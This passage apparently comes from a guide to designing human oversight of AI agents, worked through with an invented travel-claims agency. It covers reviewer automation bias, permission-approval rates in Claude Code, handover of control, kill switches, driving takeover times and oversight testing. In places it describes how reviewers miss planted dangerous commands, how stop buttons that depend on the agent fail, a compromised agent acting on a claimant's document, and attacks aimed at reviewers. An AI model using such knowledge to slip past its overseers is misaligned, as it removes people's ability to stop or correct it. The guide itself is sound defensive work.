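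The study could not test why the workers did so well, but De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest some likely reasons. The workers could still open the original records, which the fault had not affected, and had time to read them. They had learned to screen calls before the tool existed. The tool also gave them only a score, not a summary that might have replaced their own reading. An officer the invented agency hires next year will never have decided claims without the agent, so the agency would have to give her that experience deliberately.

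Experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) suggest that people may not defer to advice simply because it comes from a machine. Participants in the Netherlands saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm's prediction than the expert's, and a second experiment had the same result.

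The second experiment also tested selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. A third experiment, with civil servants, again found no automation bias, and no selective adherence either. It took place soon after a scandal over discrimination in Dutch childcare benefits, which may have made officials more careful.

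This is less reassuring than it seems. The comparison shows that people did not trust the algorithm more than an expert, but they could have trusted both too much. If an officer defers to a wrong recommendation, the traveller loses the same $40 whether it came from an agent or a colleague.

*‘Just like I thought’* reports a similar pattern among Dutch police officers who used a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. They trusted and followed recommendations that matched their own professional intuition. This can protect the public when an experienced officer recognises bad advice, but it does little when the officer and the system share a prejudice. If an officer in the invented agency believes rural travellers exaggerate their journeys, she may catch an overpayment to one of them but miss a wrongful refusal.

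### When a reviewer improves the result

Even a conscientious reviewer can make a good system's decisions worse. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. People working with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

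The loss depended on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. When the person was better, the combination outperformed both by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people identified fake hotel reviews with 55 per cent accuracy and the AI with 73 per cent, but together they reached only 69 per cent. In classifying pictures of birds, people were 81 per cent accurate, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

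In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as a reviewer does. The results therefore support sending officers the cases they handle better than the agent. An officer who calls a bus company about an illegible receipt can learn something the agent doesn't know, but if she only adds up the same fares again, she is more likely to introduce an error than to find one.

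Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's follow-up in *AutoAnalysis* (2026) covers newer systems. It pools 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 results where the AI was also tested alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35.

AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for the follow-up, and the researchers checked only small samples of this work, so individual figures may contain errors. But the follow-up agrees with the earlier analysis, which makes the main finding more credible. Even if human review doesn't improve accuracy, an agency may need a person to decide for legal or ethical reasons. But it can't assume that a reviewer improves accuracy unless it has compared the agent's results with and without review.

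### What a high approval rate shows

Users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97 per cent of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The figure in an earlier Anthropic post was 93 per cent. Anthropic published the newer figure to support replacing most of these requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly.

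A high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because most requests may deserve approval. Suppose officers at the hypothetical agency review 240 claims a day, and 18 of those claims are wrong. The table shows four ways the officers might respond.

| What the officers do | Approval rate | Wrong decisions caught |
|---|---|---|
| Reject exactly the 18 wrong decisions | 92.5% | 18 |
| Reject 18 claims at random | 92.5% | 1 |
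| Catch 60% of the wrong decisions and reject 1% of the correct ones | 94.6% | 11 |
| Approve everything | 100% | 0 |

Officers who reject only the wrong decisions have the same approval rate as officers who reject the same number at random. But the rate does limit how many errors they can have caught. If 18 of the decisions on the 240 claims were wrong and the officers approved 233 (97 per cent), they rejected only 7, so at least 11 wrong decisions went through. To do this calculation, the agency needs to know how many decisions were wrong, which it can learn only from an independent check or from errors it planted itself.

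In a test for Anthropic, a research vendor gave coding work to 1,053 paid testers and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which did nothing if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) rejected the command. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent).

Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Fatigue could explain the fall but not the low starting rate. Apparently, most testers were not judging the requests even before they got tired.

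The testers worked in a test environment, with none of their own work at risk. A programmer protecting her own database, or an officer who has to answer for a payment, might do better. The automated check also did worse in Anthropic's earlier test, where it let through 17 per cent of 52 risky actions drawn from real sessions. Anthropic conceded in reporting that test that the check was arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully, and the company still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

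Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it submits for approval, compared with 3 per cent of its requests to take a single action. The 39 per cent doesn't measure vigilance, since many users who rejected a plan may only have wanted a different solution. But a plan describes work that the user cares about, while a single command may mean little to her. Similarly, an officer may find it easier to judge "refuse this traveller's hospital fare" than "set status to 4".

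Approval rates also leave out the requests that people have switched off. About 62 per cent of Claude Code's users had either used a mode that bypasses permission requests or told it to stop asking about shell commands. The technology news site The Decoder reports that new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20 per cent of sessions. The figure is over 40 per cent for users with around 750 sessions or more, though they also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users.

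Anthropic interprets the change as trust building steadily, but adds that some users may just be adjusting the default settings to suit themselves. Either way, these experienced users have largely moved from reviewing the system's work to operating the system. In a claims service, the same change would turn a required approval into one that can be switched off, and the agency should make that decision rather than a tired officer.

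### Fewer requests, and a judgement first

Anthropic's test suggests that sending reviewers fewer cases to reduce fatigue would help but would not be enough, since detection was low even before the testers had seen many requests. Officers would also miss any errors in the claims they no longer reviewed. Suppose that half of the 240 escalated claims contain only 3 of the 18 wrong decisions. If the agent settled those claims itself, each officer would have 16 minutes per remaining claim instead of 8. But officers who had caught 60 per cent of the 18 errors would need to catch at least 72 per cent of the remaining 15 for travellers to be no worse off.

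Another remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the agent's. This is a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think before they can rely on the system's answer. *To trust or to think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested three kinds. Some people had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. People in these groups followed fewer wrong suggestions than people who received a suggestion and an explanation straight away.

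However, the participants gave their worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. A manager who chose a review screen by staff survey might therefore reject the version that worked best. She should explain to officers why the extra step is there and judge the step by the errors they catch.

The step also takes time. Suppose an officer in the invented agency needs 12 minutes to decide a claim without the agent's answer and 8 minutes with it. If the answer were always hidden, she could decide only 40 claims a day. The agency could compromise by hiding the answer on one claim in five, chosen at random. Her average would then be 8.8 minutes, and she could decide 54 claims a day. For refusals that would do serious harm, the agency could hide the answer every time.

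An officer in a hurry could enter any number just to reveal the agent's answer, so the screen should require a real judgement, such as the payable amount for each journey. The log should keep both her first answer and her final one. If she usually changes correct answers to match the agent's wrong ones, the agency will know that she can judge the claims but doesn't trust herself to disagree.

### Reasons, explanations and a second reviewer

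The evidence for requiring written reasons is indirect. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which social accountability, the expectation of having to justify a decision to others, reduced automation bias. But many systems require a reason only for a rejection, which makes approval the easier choice. The invented agency should require a reason for both approvals and rejections, or for neither. It should also not let the agent draft the reason, because the officer could approve the draft without reading it.

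Explanations from the AI are a popular remedy, but the results are mixed. The 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence levels made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. Explanations also didn't change how much the Dutch police officers trusted the system's recommendations. In the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with larger improvements over people working alone, but Vaccaro and colleagues call this finding exploratory because experiments with explanations may also have differed in other ways.

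Even if the newer result holds, it doesn't show that explanations help people catch errors. A reviewer who accepts more of an accurate system's answers will do better on average, even if she also accepts more of its mistakes. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite work in which explanations misled users. They also cite a study of Facebook's News Feed in which explanations helped people understand the system but not judge whether its output was correct.

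In the invented agency, the agent might explain that it refused a claim because "the receipt is dated after the appointment". The explanation is clear and plausible, so an officer could easily accept it without noticing that the agent had confused the day with the month. A link to the date on the receipt would be more useful, because she could check it herself in a few seconds.

A second reviewer helps only if she judges the case separately. If each of two officers misses 40 per cent of errors and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss 16 per cent of them. If the second officer sees a claim the first has approved and approves it too because the first officer did, the figure stays at 40 per cent. Even when she can't see the first officer's decision, the figure will probably be between 16 and 40 per cent, because colleagues with the same training find the same errors hard to spot.

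Reviewing every claim twice would also halve the officers' capacity to 120 claims a day, so the agency should reserve second reviews for claims involving serious harm and a small random sample of the others, including approvals. In Allegheny County, workers had to involve a supervisor only when they disagreed with the tool, which discourages correct rejections of its advice as well as mistaken ones.

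Software can do part of the second reviewer's job. In Anthropic's test, the automated check alone would have stopped 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and adding the human testers would have raised that to only 943. But the check was designed to catch destructive commands, which are easier to describe in advance than an unreasonable refusal. A claims agency might use a similar check for duplicate journeys and altered bank details, and leave officers to decide whether a traveller had a good reason for missing her train.

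### Training and protected time

Criterion 7 of the technical standard requires agencies to train staff regularly. Its notes suggest tailoring the training to each role, considering the needs of people with disability, and using simulations and realistic practice environments. The Digital Transformation Agency adds more specific measures under Criterion 8, including training on the particular technology, performance assessments, peer reviews, random audits and a regular feedback loop for incorrect AI outcomes.

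A weekly feedback email that listed only the agent's errors could make officers too reluctant to rely on the agent. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that people rely less on an algorithm after repeatedly seeing it make the same mistake, and that giving them some control over it can counter this. If the invented agency's officers began to reject 5 per cent of the agent's correct decisions instead of 1 per cent, this would affect about 11 travellers a day, up from about 2.

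A better training session would use past claims with known answers, including some the agent decided correctly and some it got wrong, in realistic proportions. Officers would decide each claim, learn the answer, and see for which kinds of claim they had trusted the agent too much or too little. New officers should first spend several weeks deciding claims without the agent, since the Allegheny workers' earlier experience may have helped them recognise bad scores. IMDA similarly recommends training that maintains employees' foundational skills.

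None of this will help much if officers have no time to use what they have learned. In the invented agency, the target of 60 claims a day left time for three rejections, but an average officer would receive 4.5 wrong decisions. Rejecting all of those and approving the rest would take her 501 minutes, 21 more than her working day. The agency should lower the target to 57 claims, which would reduce the four officers' capacity from 240 to about 230 a day.

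The agency could recover some of that time by making rejection simpler. If officers used a standard letter and a supervisor checked the decision afterwards instead of signing it beforehand, the 25 minutes might fall to 12. The agency should also avoid rating officers on how many claims they review. Otherwise an officer who spends 40 minutes establishing that a traveller was wrongly refused will look worse than a colleague who approved five refusals in the same time.

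## Handing control from the system to a person

An officer who reviews an escalated claim settles one decision while the agent carries on with the rest. When the agent cannot safely carry on, somebody has to take over the whole queue, often at short notice and during a fault. The designer has to work out what starts this transfer, how long it can safely take, and what happens if nobody takes over.

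### What changes hands

ISO/IEC describes control of an AI system in terms of control points, which are the parts of its interface where someone can apply a control. A control point may be a software function, a physical switch or a component that receives signals. In the invented agency, the control points include the setting that lets the agent take new claims, the button that holds payments, and the agent's login to the payment system.

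Problems arise when the control points one side releases differ from those the other takes over. Suppose an officer takes over new claims but the agent keeps its login to the payment system. The agent can still pay the claims it has already decided, so neither is fully in charge of the queue. The designer should therefore list the control points that each transfer has to include.

ISO/IEC also notes that a transfer changes who can apply the controls but does not apply any of them. Accepting the queue, for example, does not stop any payments. If payments should stop during the transfer, the designer has to arrange that separately, preferably before an officer accepts the queue.

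Both sides of a transfer can involve uncertainty. The officer may not know which payments have gone out, and the agent may have no record that she has taken over. A transfer also disrupts work. ISO/IEC's ideal transfer stays within reasonable limits of time and complexity and interrupts both sides as little as possible. A false alarm that stopped the invented agency's agent for 20 minutes would delay about 80 claims and take an officer away from her reviews.

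### What should start a transfer

Five kinds of trigger cover most of the cases in which the agent should stop being in charge:

| Trigger | Example in the invented agency | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Operation outside tested conditions | A flood closes a railway, and 400 travellers claim for coaches, which the agency never tested | Hold the coach claims |
| Lost inputs | The register of past payments stops responding or returns old data | Hold all payments |
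| Repeated failure | The fare database fails on 20 claims in ten minutes | Stop taking new claims |
| Suspected compromise | After reading a claimant's document, the agent opens files unrelated to her claim | Cut the agent's access |
| An operator's own request | An officer sees a pattern she cannot explain | Hold all payments |

"Outside tested conditions" is too vague for software to detect, so the agency could list the types of journey covered in its tests and check each claim against that list. If coach journeys weren't on the list, a single coach claim would only need escalation, but 400 in a day would be more than the officers could review. The agency could then transfer control of coach claims to a person while the agent continues to process train claims.

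Stale input is harder to detect than missing input. If the register returned yesterday's data, every duplicate check would appear to succeed. The software should therefore check the time of the latest entry as well as the connection.

A fallback can hide repeated failures. In its notes to AGT.3.5, the DTA suggests fallbacks for when a tool fails, times out or returns an unexpected response. If the invented agency's agent switched to a saved copy of the fare table, it could go on paying last year's fares for weeks. Each fallback needs a time limit, after which the system starts handing control to a person.

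An operator should be able to take control without first giving a reason, which she can record afterwards. If a manager criticised her for every false alarm, she would learn to wait until she was certain, and by then many more payments would have gone out.

### The transfer, step by step

Suppose the invented agency's register of past payments fails at 2 p.m.

1. *Trigger.* After three failed checks in a row, software outside the agent holds all payments and stops the agent from taking new claims.

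2. *Warning.* An alarm sounds at the operator's desk, and the message gives the fault and its effect: "No duplicate checks since 2.00. Payments on hold." A bare error code would leave her to work out the effect herself.

3. *Summary of the current state.* The screen shows when the register last worked, how many claims the agent has decided since, which payments have left the agency, which claims are half finished and which travellers need money soonest. The figures come from the payment system and the tool logs, not from the agent's own account.

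4. *Acceptance by a named person.* The operator confirms, under her own login, that she is taking over the queue. Silencing the alarm doesn't count. A message to a shared inbox doesn't either, since each of the four officers might assume that another had dealt with it.

5. *Confirmation of who is in charge.* Everyone's screen shows her name and the time. The software also checks that each control point has changed hands. If the agent's login still works, the screen should show the transfer as incomplete.

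6. *Fallback if nobody accepts.* The payments stay on hold. After 2 minutes the system calls a second officer, and after 10 it calls a manager.

7. *Return of control.* The agent stays stopped when the register comes back. The operator marks the claims that officers have settled, so that the agent does not decide them again. Staff then run the 100 claims with known answers, and a person with the authority to restart the agent does so.

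The times and names from these steps also provide most of the evidence for the "auditable system takeover" in Criterion 36. For the last step, the invented agency could adapt Criterion 117, in which the Digital Transformation Agency suggests sending only part of the traffic to a new version of a system at first. The agent might decide a tenth of the claims for an hour before the agency returned the rest to it.

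The fallback is safe only for a while. ISO/IEC defines a safe state as one that neither has unwanted consequences nor leads to them. Holding every payment nearly meets this definition for an hour, but by evening the hold has left a traveller unable to pay for tomorrow's trip to hospital, and she is about to miss her appointment. The agency should give each safe state an expiry time, after which it switches to its continuity plan, which could include paying small medical fares without the duplicate check.

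### How long the person has

Some faults set off no alarm. Suppose the operator at the invented agency needs 5 minutes to notice such a fault, 10 to understand it and 1 to stop the agent. At 4 claims a minute, the agent decides 64 more claims in those 16 minutes. If each claim leads to an immediate payment, all 64 payments go out before she stops the agent.

Most of that time goes on understanding the fault. A clearer summary that cut this from 10 minutes to 4 would save 24 payments, while a faster stop button could save at most 4.

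The agency could also hold every payment for 30 minutes before sending it to the bank. When the operator stopped the agent after 16 minutes, the oldest suspect payment would still be held for another 14 minutes, so she could cancel all 64. Travellers would barely notice the delay. Officers would still have to check which of the 64 were wrong, which at 8 minutes each would take one officer more than a working day.

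An automatic pause works differently. If software detects the fault and stops the agent within a minute, only 4 payments go out, however long the operator takes. Meanwhile, new claims pile up:

| | No protection | 30-minute hold | Automatic pause after 1 minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments sent if the operator takes 16 minutes | 64 | 0 | 4 |
| Payments sent if she takes 45 minutes | 180 | 60 | 4 |
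| New claims waiting after 45 minutes | 0 | 0 | 176 |

The pause is better when the operator is slow, but it works only for faults that software can detect. The hold gives her some time even when the software has missed the fault. The invented agency should use both, because neither is much of a burden. A false pause would delay about 60 train fares by at most 15 minutes. An ambulance service could not accept the same delay and would need a much more reliable trigger.

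The hold should be long enough to cover a slow takeover. If an agency based its length on the average takeover time, the hold would end before slower takeovers were complete, and the agency would lose money in those cases.

### What happens in cars

Researchers have measured takeovers most thoroughly in automated driving, where regulators have also written exact rules for them. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane for long periods without input from the driver, at up to 130 km/h. Drivers may use them on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The regulation has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record.

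When the system reaches its limits, it issues a transition demand, which asks the driver to take over. The car keeps driving, though it may slow down, and it turns off any film or game on its built-in screens. The demand must become stronger within 4 seconds. If the driver still does not respond, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, braking fairly gently to a stop with its hazard lights on. The manoeuvre can start no earlier than 10 seconds after the demand, except in a severe failure, when it can start immediately.

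The car must wait at least 10 seconds for the driver to take over, but the United Nations does not present this as the time a driver needs. A driver who has fallen asleep will not respond in time, and the car will stop by itself. The regulation also requires the system to check throughout the journey that the driver is available.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Takeover time, defined as the interval between the request or critical event and the driver's first intervention, such as braking or steering, averaged 2.72 seconds. A designer who allowed drivers 3 seconds based on this average would make a serious mistake, for several reasons.

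First, it is an average of 520 figures that Zhang and colleagues collected, each usually the mean for a group of drivers in one set of conditions. These figures ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and individual drivers varied more. In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, slides on the same analysis, Martens and Zhang (2020) warn that some people could have taken much longer than the mean, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution.

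The distribution of takeover times also has a long tail of slow takeovers. Suppose nine out of ten takeovers in the invented agency took 2 minutes and the tenth took 22. The average would be 4 minutes, but a 4-minute limit would be 18 minutes too short for the tenth takeover. In the driving studies, groups with a longer average also varied more, with a correlation of 0.82 between the mean and the standard deviation, so the mean is least informative in the slowest conditions.

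Takeover times also depend on how much time people have. Drivers took 1.35 seconds longer on average when experimenters gave them a large time budget instead of a small one. The longest mean takeover time came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, where drivers had no reason to hurry. Zhang and colleagues suggest distinguishing how fast people can take over from how fast they choose to.

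Finally, a fast takeover may be a bad one, because takeover time is measured only until the driver first touches the brake or wheel. *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior* found that drivers reacted faster in more urgent situations but handled the car more roughly. Similarly, if an officer at the invented agency stopped the agent within a minute and then released the wrong payments, the takeover time would not reflect the mistake.

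### How much time is enough

Many experiments give drivers 7 seconds to take over from an automated car, and Mercedes-Benz gives them 10. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, tested the 7-second budget on 57 people in a simulator. Participants did a memory task while the car travelled at 100 km/h towards a crash site. After the warning, they had to take over and change lanes.

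In denser traffic, people felt they had less time, saw the situation as riskier and braked harder. Seven seconds was more adequate on an empty road than on a busy one. Liang and colleagues suggest replacing the fixed time budget with a prediction of how long a particular driver will take in a particular situation, plus a buffer for the manoeuvre.

In the study, drivers did best when 5 to 6 seconds remained after they had regained control. However, everyone started with 7 seconds, so the drivers with 5 or 6 left had reacted within about 2. This compares quick drivers with slow ones and can't show how well the slow ones would have done with a longer warning. The drivers also said how much time they would have liked, which is more direct evidence, but of preference rather than safety.

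In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles and concluded that giving drivers more time than they need to take over improves results up to a point, but giving them unnecessarily long makes results worse. One reason is that people may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. Most of this research was done in simulators. Only 5 of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled used a real car, and Liang and colleagues warn that takeover times on the road can differ substantially from those in simulators.

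### What carries over to an office

The figures in seconds don't carry over. A driver has to move her hands and eyes, while an officer has to work out what has gone wrong with hundreds of records. But several features of the driving rules would improve the invented agency's design:

- Carmakers have to declare in advance the types of situation that will produce a transition demand. The agency can do the same in its oversight register.
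- The demand ends only when the driver switches the system off or the car starts its stopping manoeuvre. An alarm in the agency should likewise continue until somebody accepts the queue or the payments are safely on hold.
- For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the request must come early enough for the car to stop first if the driver ignores it. If new fare rules start on 1 July and the agent is not ready for them, officers should take over the affected claims before that date.
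- After a minimum risk manoeuvre, the driver cannot use the system again until she has restarted the engine. A deliberate restart would also prevent the agent from resuming while an officer was still working through its queue.

Some results on warnings probably apply too. Drivers took over about 1.4 seconds sooner with a sound or vibration than with a visual warning alone, though few studies compared them. Holding a phone or other device added 1.33 seconds to the time drivers needed to take over. An officer in the middle of a difficult review will also need time to put it aside. The agency might therefore lengthen the payment hold from 30 minutes to 60 over lunch, when one officer is covering two jobs.

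In other ways, handing over control is easier in an office. The agency can stop the payment system first and let the officer take over afterwards, whereas a car on a motorway usually has to keep driving until the driver is ready.

The officer's task is larger than the driver's, however. A driver can match the automation's speed, but four officers cannot decide 2,000 claims a day, so they have to choose which claims to settle first. Unlike a driver, who deals only with the road ahead, an officer also inherits the agent's earlier decisions and may have to recover payments, correct letters and reopen refusals from before the alarm.

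### Stopping the agent and undoing its work

The DTA's notes to AGT.3.4 include mapping kill switches to operational controls. In practice, this means specifying what each switch stops. One large red button would be too crude for the invented agency, which needs at least three:

- *Finish and stop.* The agent completes the claims it has started and takes no new ones. This suits a planned handover.
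- *Hold payments.* The agent can go on preparing decisions, but no money or letters leave the agency. This suits a lost connection.
- *Cut access.* The payment system and the claims files reject the agent's login at once. This suits a suspected compromise.

The first switch resembles the Digital Transformation Agency's recommendation for updates (Criterion 119), which is to let active requests finish before shutting the system down. Using this switch would be dangerous if somebody had planted instructions in the agent, because the claims in progress might be the fraudulent ones.

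A switch should not depend on the agent's cooperation. ISO/IEC uses the term "out of control state" for an unsafe state in which a system cannot receive or carry out instructions, perhaps because of a broken connection, a lack of computing resources or a security problem. A button that sent the agent a message to stop would fail in that state, but the button would still work if it made the payment system reject the agent's login.

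Cutting off the agent's access can leave claims half finished. Suppose the agent sends a payment and loses its login before it can mark the claim as paid. The officer who takes over sees the claim listed as unpaid and pays it again. If the agent instead marks the claim as paid first and loses its login before sending the money, the traveller gets nothing, although her record shows that she was paid.

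Databases avoid this with transactions, groups of operations that either all take effect or all fail. The invented agency can put its own steps into one transaction, such as updating the claim and creating the payment order, but not a bank transfer that has already gone through. To prevent a second transfer, the payment system has to check officers' payments as well as the agent's for repeated claim numbers. The summary on the officer's screen should list any claim whose records disagree.

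Rollback, which restores an earlier version of the software, is useful after a faulty update. Criterion 123 recommends rolling back automatically for critical failures that the agency has defined in advance, and having a person analyse any other failure and decide what to do. This division is sensible because rollback can make some problems worse. If the new version had been released with higher fare rates, the old one would underpay everyone. If the fault lay in the fare database, restoring the agent would not fix it and might delay the search for the cause.

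Stopping the system or rolling it back can't undo effects outside it. ISO/IEC advises considering irreversible side effects carefully. A traveller who cancelled an appointment because of a wrongful refusal doesn't get it back when the agency restores last week's software. Whoever reopens the incorrect decisions should therefore contact her too.

### Keeping the skills to take over

A handover works only if the person taking over can still do the work. After a shutdown, the invented agency's four officers would have to decide claims without the agent's answers. At 12 minutes a claim, they could decide 160 a day instead of 240. If they were out of practice and needed 20 minutes a claim, they could decide only 96 a day, less than 5 per cent of the normal volume.

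An organisation can lose the ability to do work manually, just as its staff can. The fare rules may now exist only in the agent's instructions, and an officer who last decided a claim two years ago may have lost her access to the payment screen. The agency should keep the rules, forms and logins for manual work up to date. Criterion 113 is compulsory and requires continuity plans for critical systems. Its notes include testing those plans.

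Practice makes takeovers faster. In the studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled, drivers were about 1 second quicker the second time they took over, a large improvement on an average of 2.72 seconds. *Simulating automated vehicle take-overs*, another review, also lists repeated exposure among the significant influences on takeover time. But the second takeover came soon after the first, within the same experiment, so these results don't show how long the benefit lasts. They also concern only taking over, which is a different skill from driving or deciding a claim.

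The invented agency has to maintain both. Officers can practise the first in takeover drills. Deciding some claims before seeing the agent's answer helps them with the second, provided some of those claims are unusual. An officer who decides only claims for simple train fares will keep up her speed but may not know what to do with a faulty batch of claims for medical journeys.

### Who takes the blame

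The person who accepts control may also get the blame for what happened before they took over. In her 2019 paper *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can bear the moral and legal responsibility for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

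One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the plane's speed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly by hand. They made serious errors, but the information they had was confusing, and automation had given them little chance to practise manual flying.

The Tempe crash was similar in some ways. The operator was looking down, but her employer had already removed other protections. Elish's argument is a reason to examine the decisions that made one person's attention so important, though it does not excuse an operator who neglects her job.

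The steps for a good transfer could make this problem worse in the invented agency. The record would show that a named officer took over at 2.16 p.m. and that 64 wrong payments went out that afternoon. A hurried investigator might attribute the payments to her, although the agent made all 64 before she accepted control.

The usual reply to Elish is that an organisation can assign responsibility in advance. The invented agency could use its register to make the programme manager answerable for the staffing and the time limits, the supplier for a faulty update, and the operator for what she does after accepting control. British rules on cars take a similar approach. According to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, a car counts as driving itself when it is in a mode where nobody controls it or needs to monitor it. The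 government decides case by case which cars qualify and publishes a list, so the driver's role is clear before anything goes wrong.

This reply is only partly convincing, because an organisation can also assign responsibility unfairly in advance. A job description that made the operator "responsible for all outputs of the system" would write the crumple zone into her contract, even though it would be clear and she might have signed it. The agency should make her responsible only for things she had the information, time and power to change. If she needs 10 minutes to understand a fault, she cannot fairly be held responsible for the payments that go out in that time, but the manager who decided to run the service without a payment hold can be.

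An operator should also be able to refuse a transfer. If the summary is blank or she is already dealing with another fault, accepting would make her responsible for a queue she cannot control. If she refuses, the payments should stay on hold and the system should call the manager, who has the authority to bring in more staff or keep the service closed.

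## Testing whether the oversight works

Many figures in an oversight plan start as guesses. A designer may assume that an officer can take over the queue within 10 minutes, or that reviewers catch 60 per cent of wrong decisions, but she needs to test both assumptions on the agency's own staff.

Criterion 97 of the Australian technical standard requires this controllability testing but, unlike the criteria just before and after it, has no explanatory notes. The Digital Transformation Agency's addendum for agentic AI does not fill this gap. The agency acknowledges there that agents rely on people to intervene when necessary, but its evaluation criteria (AGT.6.1 to AGT.6.4) cover the agents and their tools, environment and memory, not the people.

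### Before launch

The oversight register can serve as the test plan. Staff trigger every condition in it on a copy of the system, with invented claimants and no connection to the bank, and check whether the right response follows. Criterion 102, also compulsory, calls for negative testing, failure testing and fault injection. In negative testing, staff give the system inputs it should reject. In fault injection, they deliberately break something, such as by disconnecting a database.

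One successful run per condition isn't enough. An alarm that sounds when the register of past payments fails might also sound whenever it is slow, and a hold that works while an officer is at her desk might lapse when she leaves. The invented agency's plan could include these runs:

| Condition | Run that should trigger it | Run that should not | What should happen if nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
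| Refusals rise in one district (monitoring) | The agent refuses 30 valid claims from the district in a morning | The agent refuses 5 claims of 50, the usual number | The alert goes to a second officer |
| A claim resembles a paid one (escalation) | A paid train fare comes in again under a new claim number | The same traveller claims for her return journey | The payment stays on hold and goes to a second reviewer |
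| The register of past payments fails (transfer of control) | The register returns yesterday's data | One check is slow and the next is normal | Payments stay on hold and the system calls a second officer, then a manager |

In each run, staff should record when they injected the fault, when the alert appeared, when the officer acted and when her action took effect. Suppose payments stop 11 minutes after the fault. The alert took 3 minutes to appear, the officer took 6 to press the button, and the payment system took 2 to stop them. Software caused nearly half the delay, but the total alone would make the officer look slow.

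If an officer doesn't respond, the testers need to find out why. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists preconditions for effective oversight that work well as a checklist. To monitor a system, people need to have the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need the authority, skill and willingness to act, and a feasible action to take. An officer who missed a rise in refusals may never have had the figure on her screen, or she may have seen it and assumed that a school holiday explained it. The first problem needs a new screen and the second needs training or better evidence.

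Officers who know that a takeover drill starts at 10 a.m. will be watching for it, so some drills should be unannounced. The invented agency could run one a month on the live service, because its 30-minute payment hold would keep travellers from noticing a short interruption. A manager who knows about the drill should be able to cancel it if a real fault occurs. Some drills should take place at lunch or when the usual operator is on leave. Criterion 108 requires scenario testing with a diverse range of users in their real working conditions, so an officer who uses a screen reader should take part.

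Drills are good at revealing problems like an expired login or a wrong phone number, but less good at establishing a success rate. Even if officers met the time limit in all 12 drills in a year, the true share of late takeovers could be as high as one in five.

The testers should also attack the oversight itself, which Gaube and colleagues identify as a possible target. They could submit 200 claims with blurred receipts in one morning, hide a forged claim among them, and see whether hurried officers approve it. This would fit under Criterion 104, which recommends adversarial testing but does not mention attacks on reviewers.

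### After launch

Criterion 128 requires agencies to keep testing periodically after deployment. Criterion 134 requires them to monitor how people and the system work together, and its notes include assessing how effective the oversight measures are. The Digital Transformation Agency suggests that interviews and live observation could provide better insights than surveys, though surveys may be cheaper. In the invented agency, an observer might notice that receipts take 40 seconds to open and that officers have stopped opening them, which few officers would volunteer in a survey.

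The notes to Criterion 41 suggest some measures of "human-machine teaming": the total time or effort a task takes, people's reaction time when the system needs human control, and the number of times the system needs human intervention. The last is harder to measure than it seems, because a log of interventions leaves out the times people should have stepped in but didn't. The notes also warn that relying on a single metric could lead to false confidence.

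IMDA suggests some indicators for regular audits of human oversight. One is the override rate, the share of reviewed outputs that reviewers reject or change. A low rate may signal rubber-stamping. Another is response time, because very quick reviews may signal automation bias or fatigue. IMDA also suggests using data analysis to find "outlier" reviewers, whose decisions differ greatly from the norm and whose oversight may be compromised.

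Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation. An officer may approve a train fare in two minutes because the claim is simple, and a 20-minute review may include a break. Response times are most useful at the extremes. An officer who approved a claim with six receipts after 20 seconds can't have read them all.

Looking for outliers assumes that most officers review decisions well. Suppose three of the invented agency's officers each change 1 per cent of the agent's decisions and the fourth changes 7 per cent. The fourth may be the only one who reads the receipts. She may also get more of the difficult bus claims, so the agency should assign claims to officers at random before comparing them.

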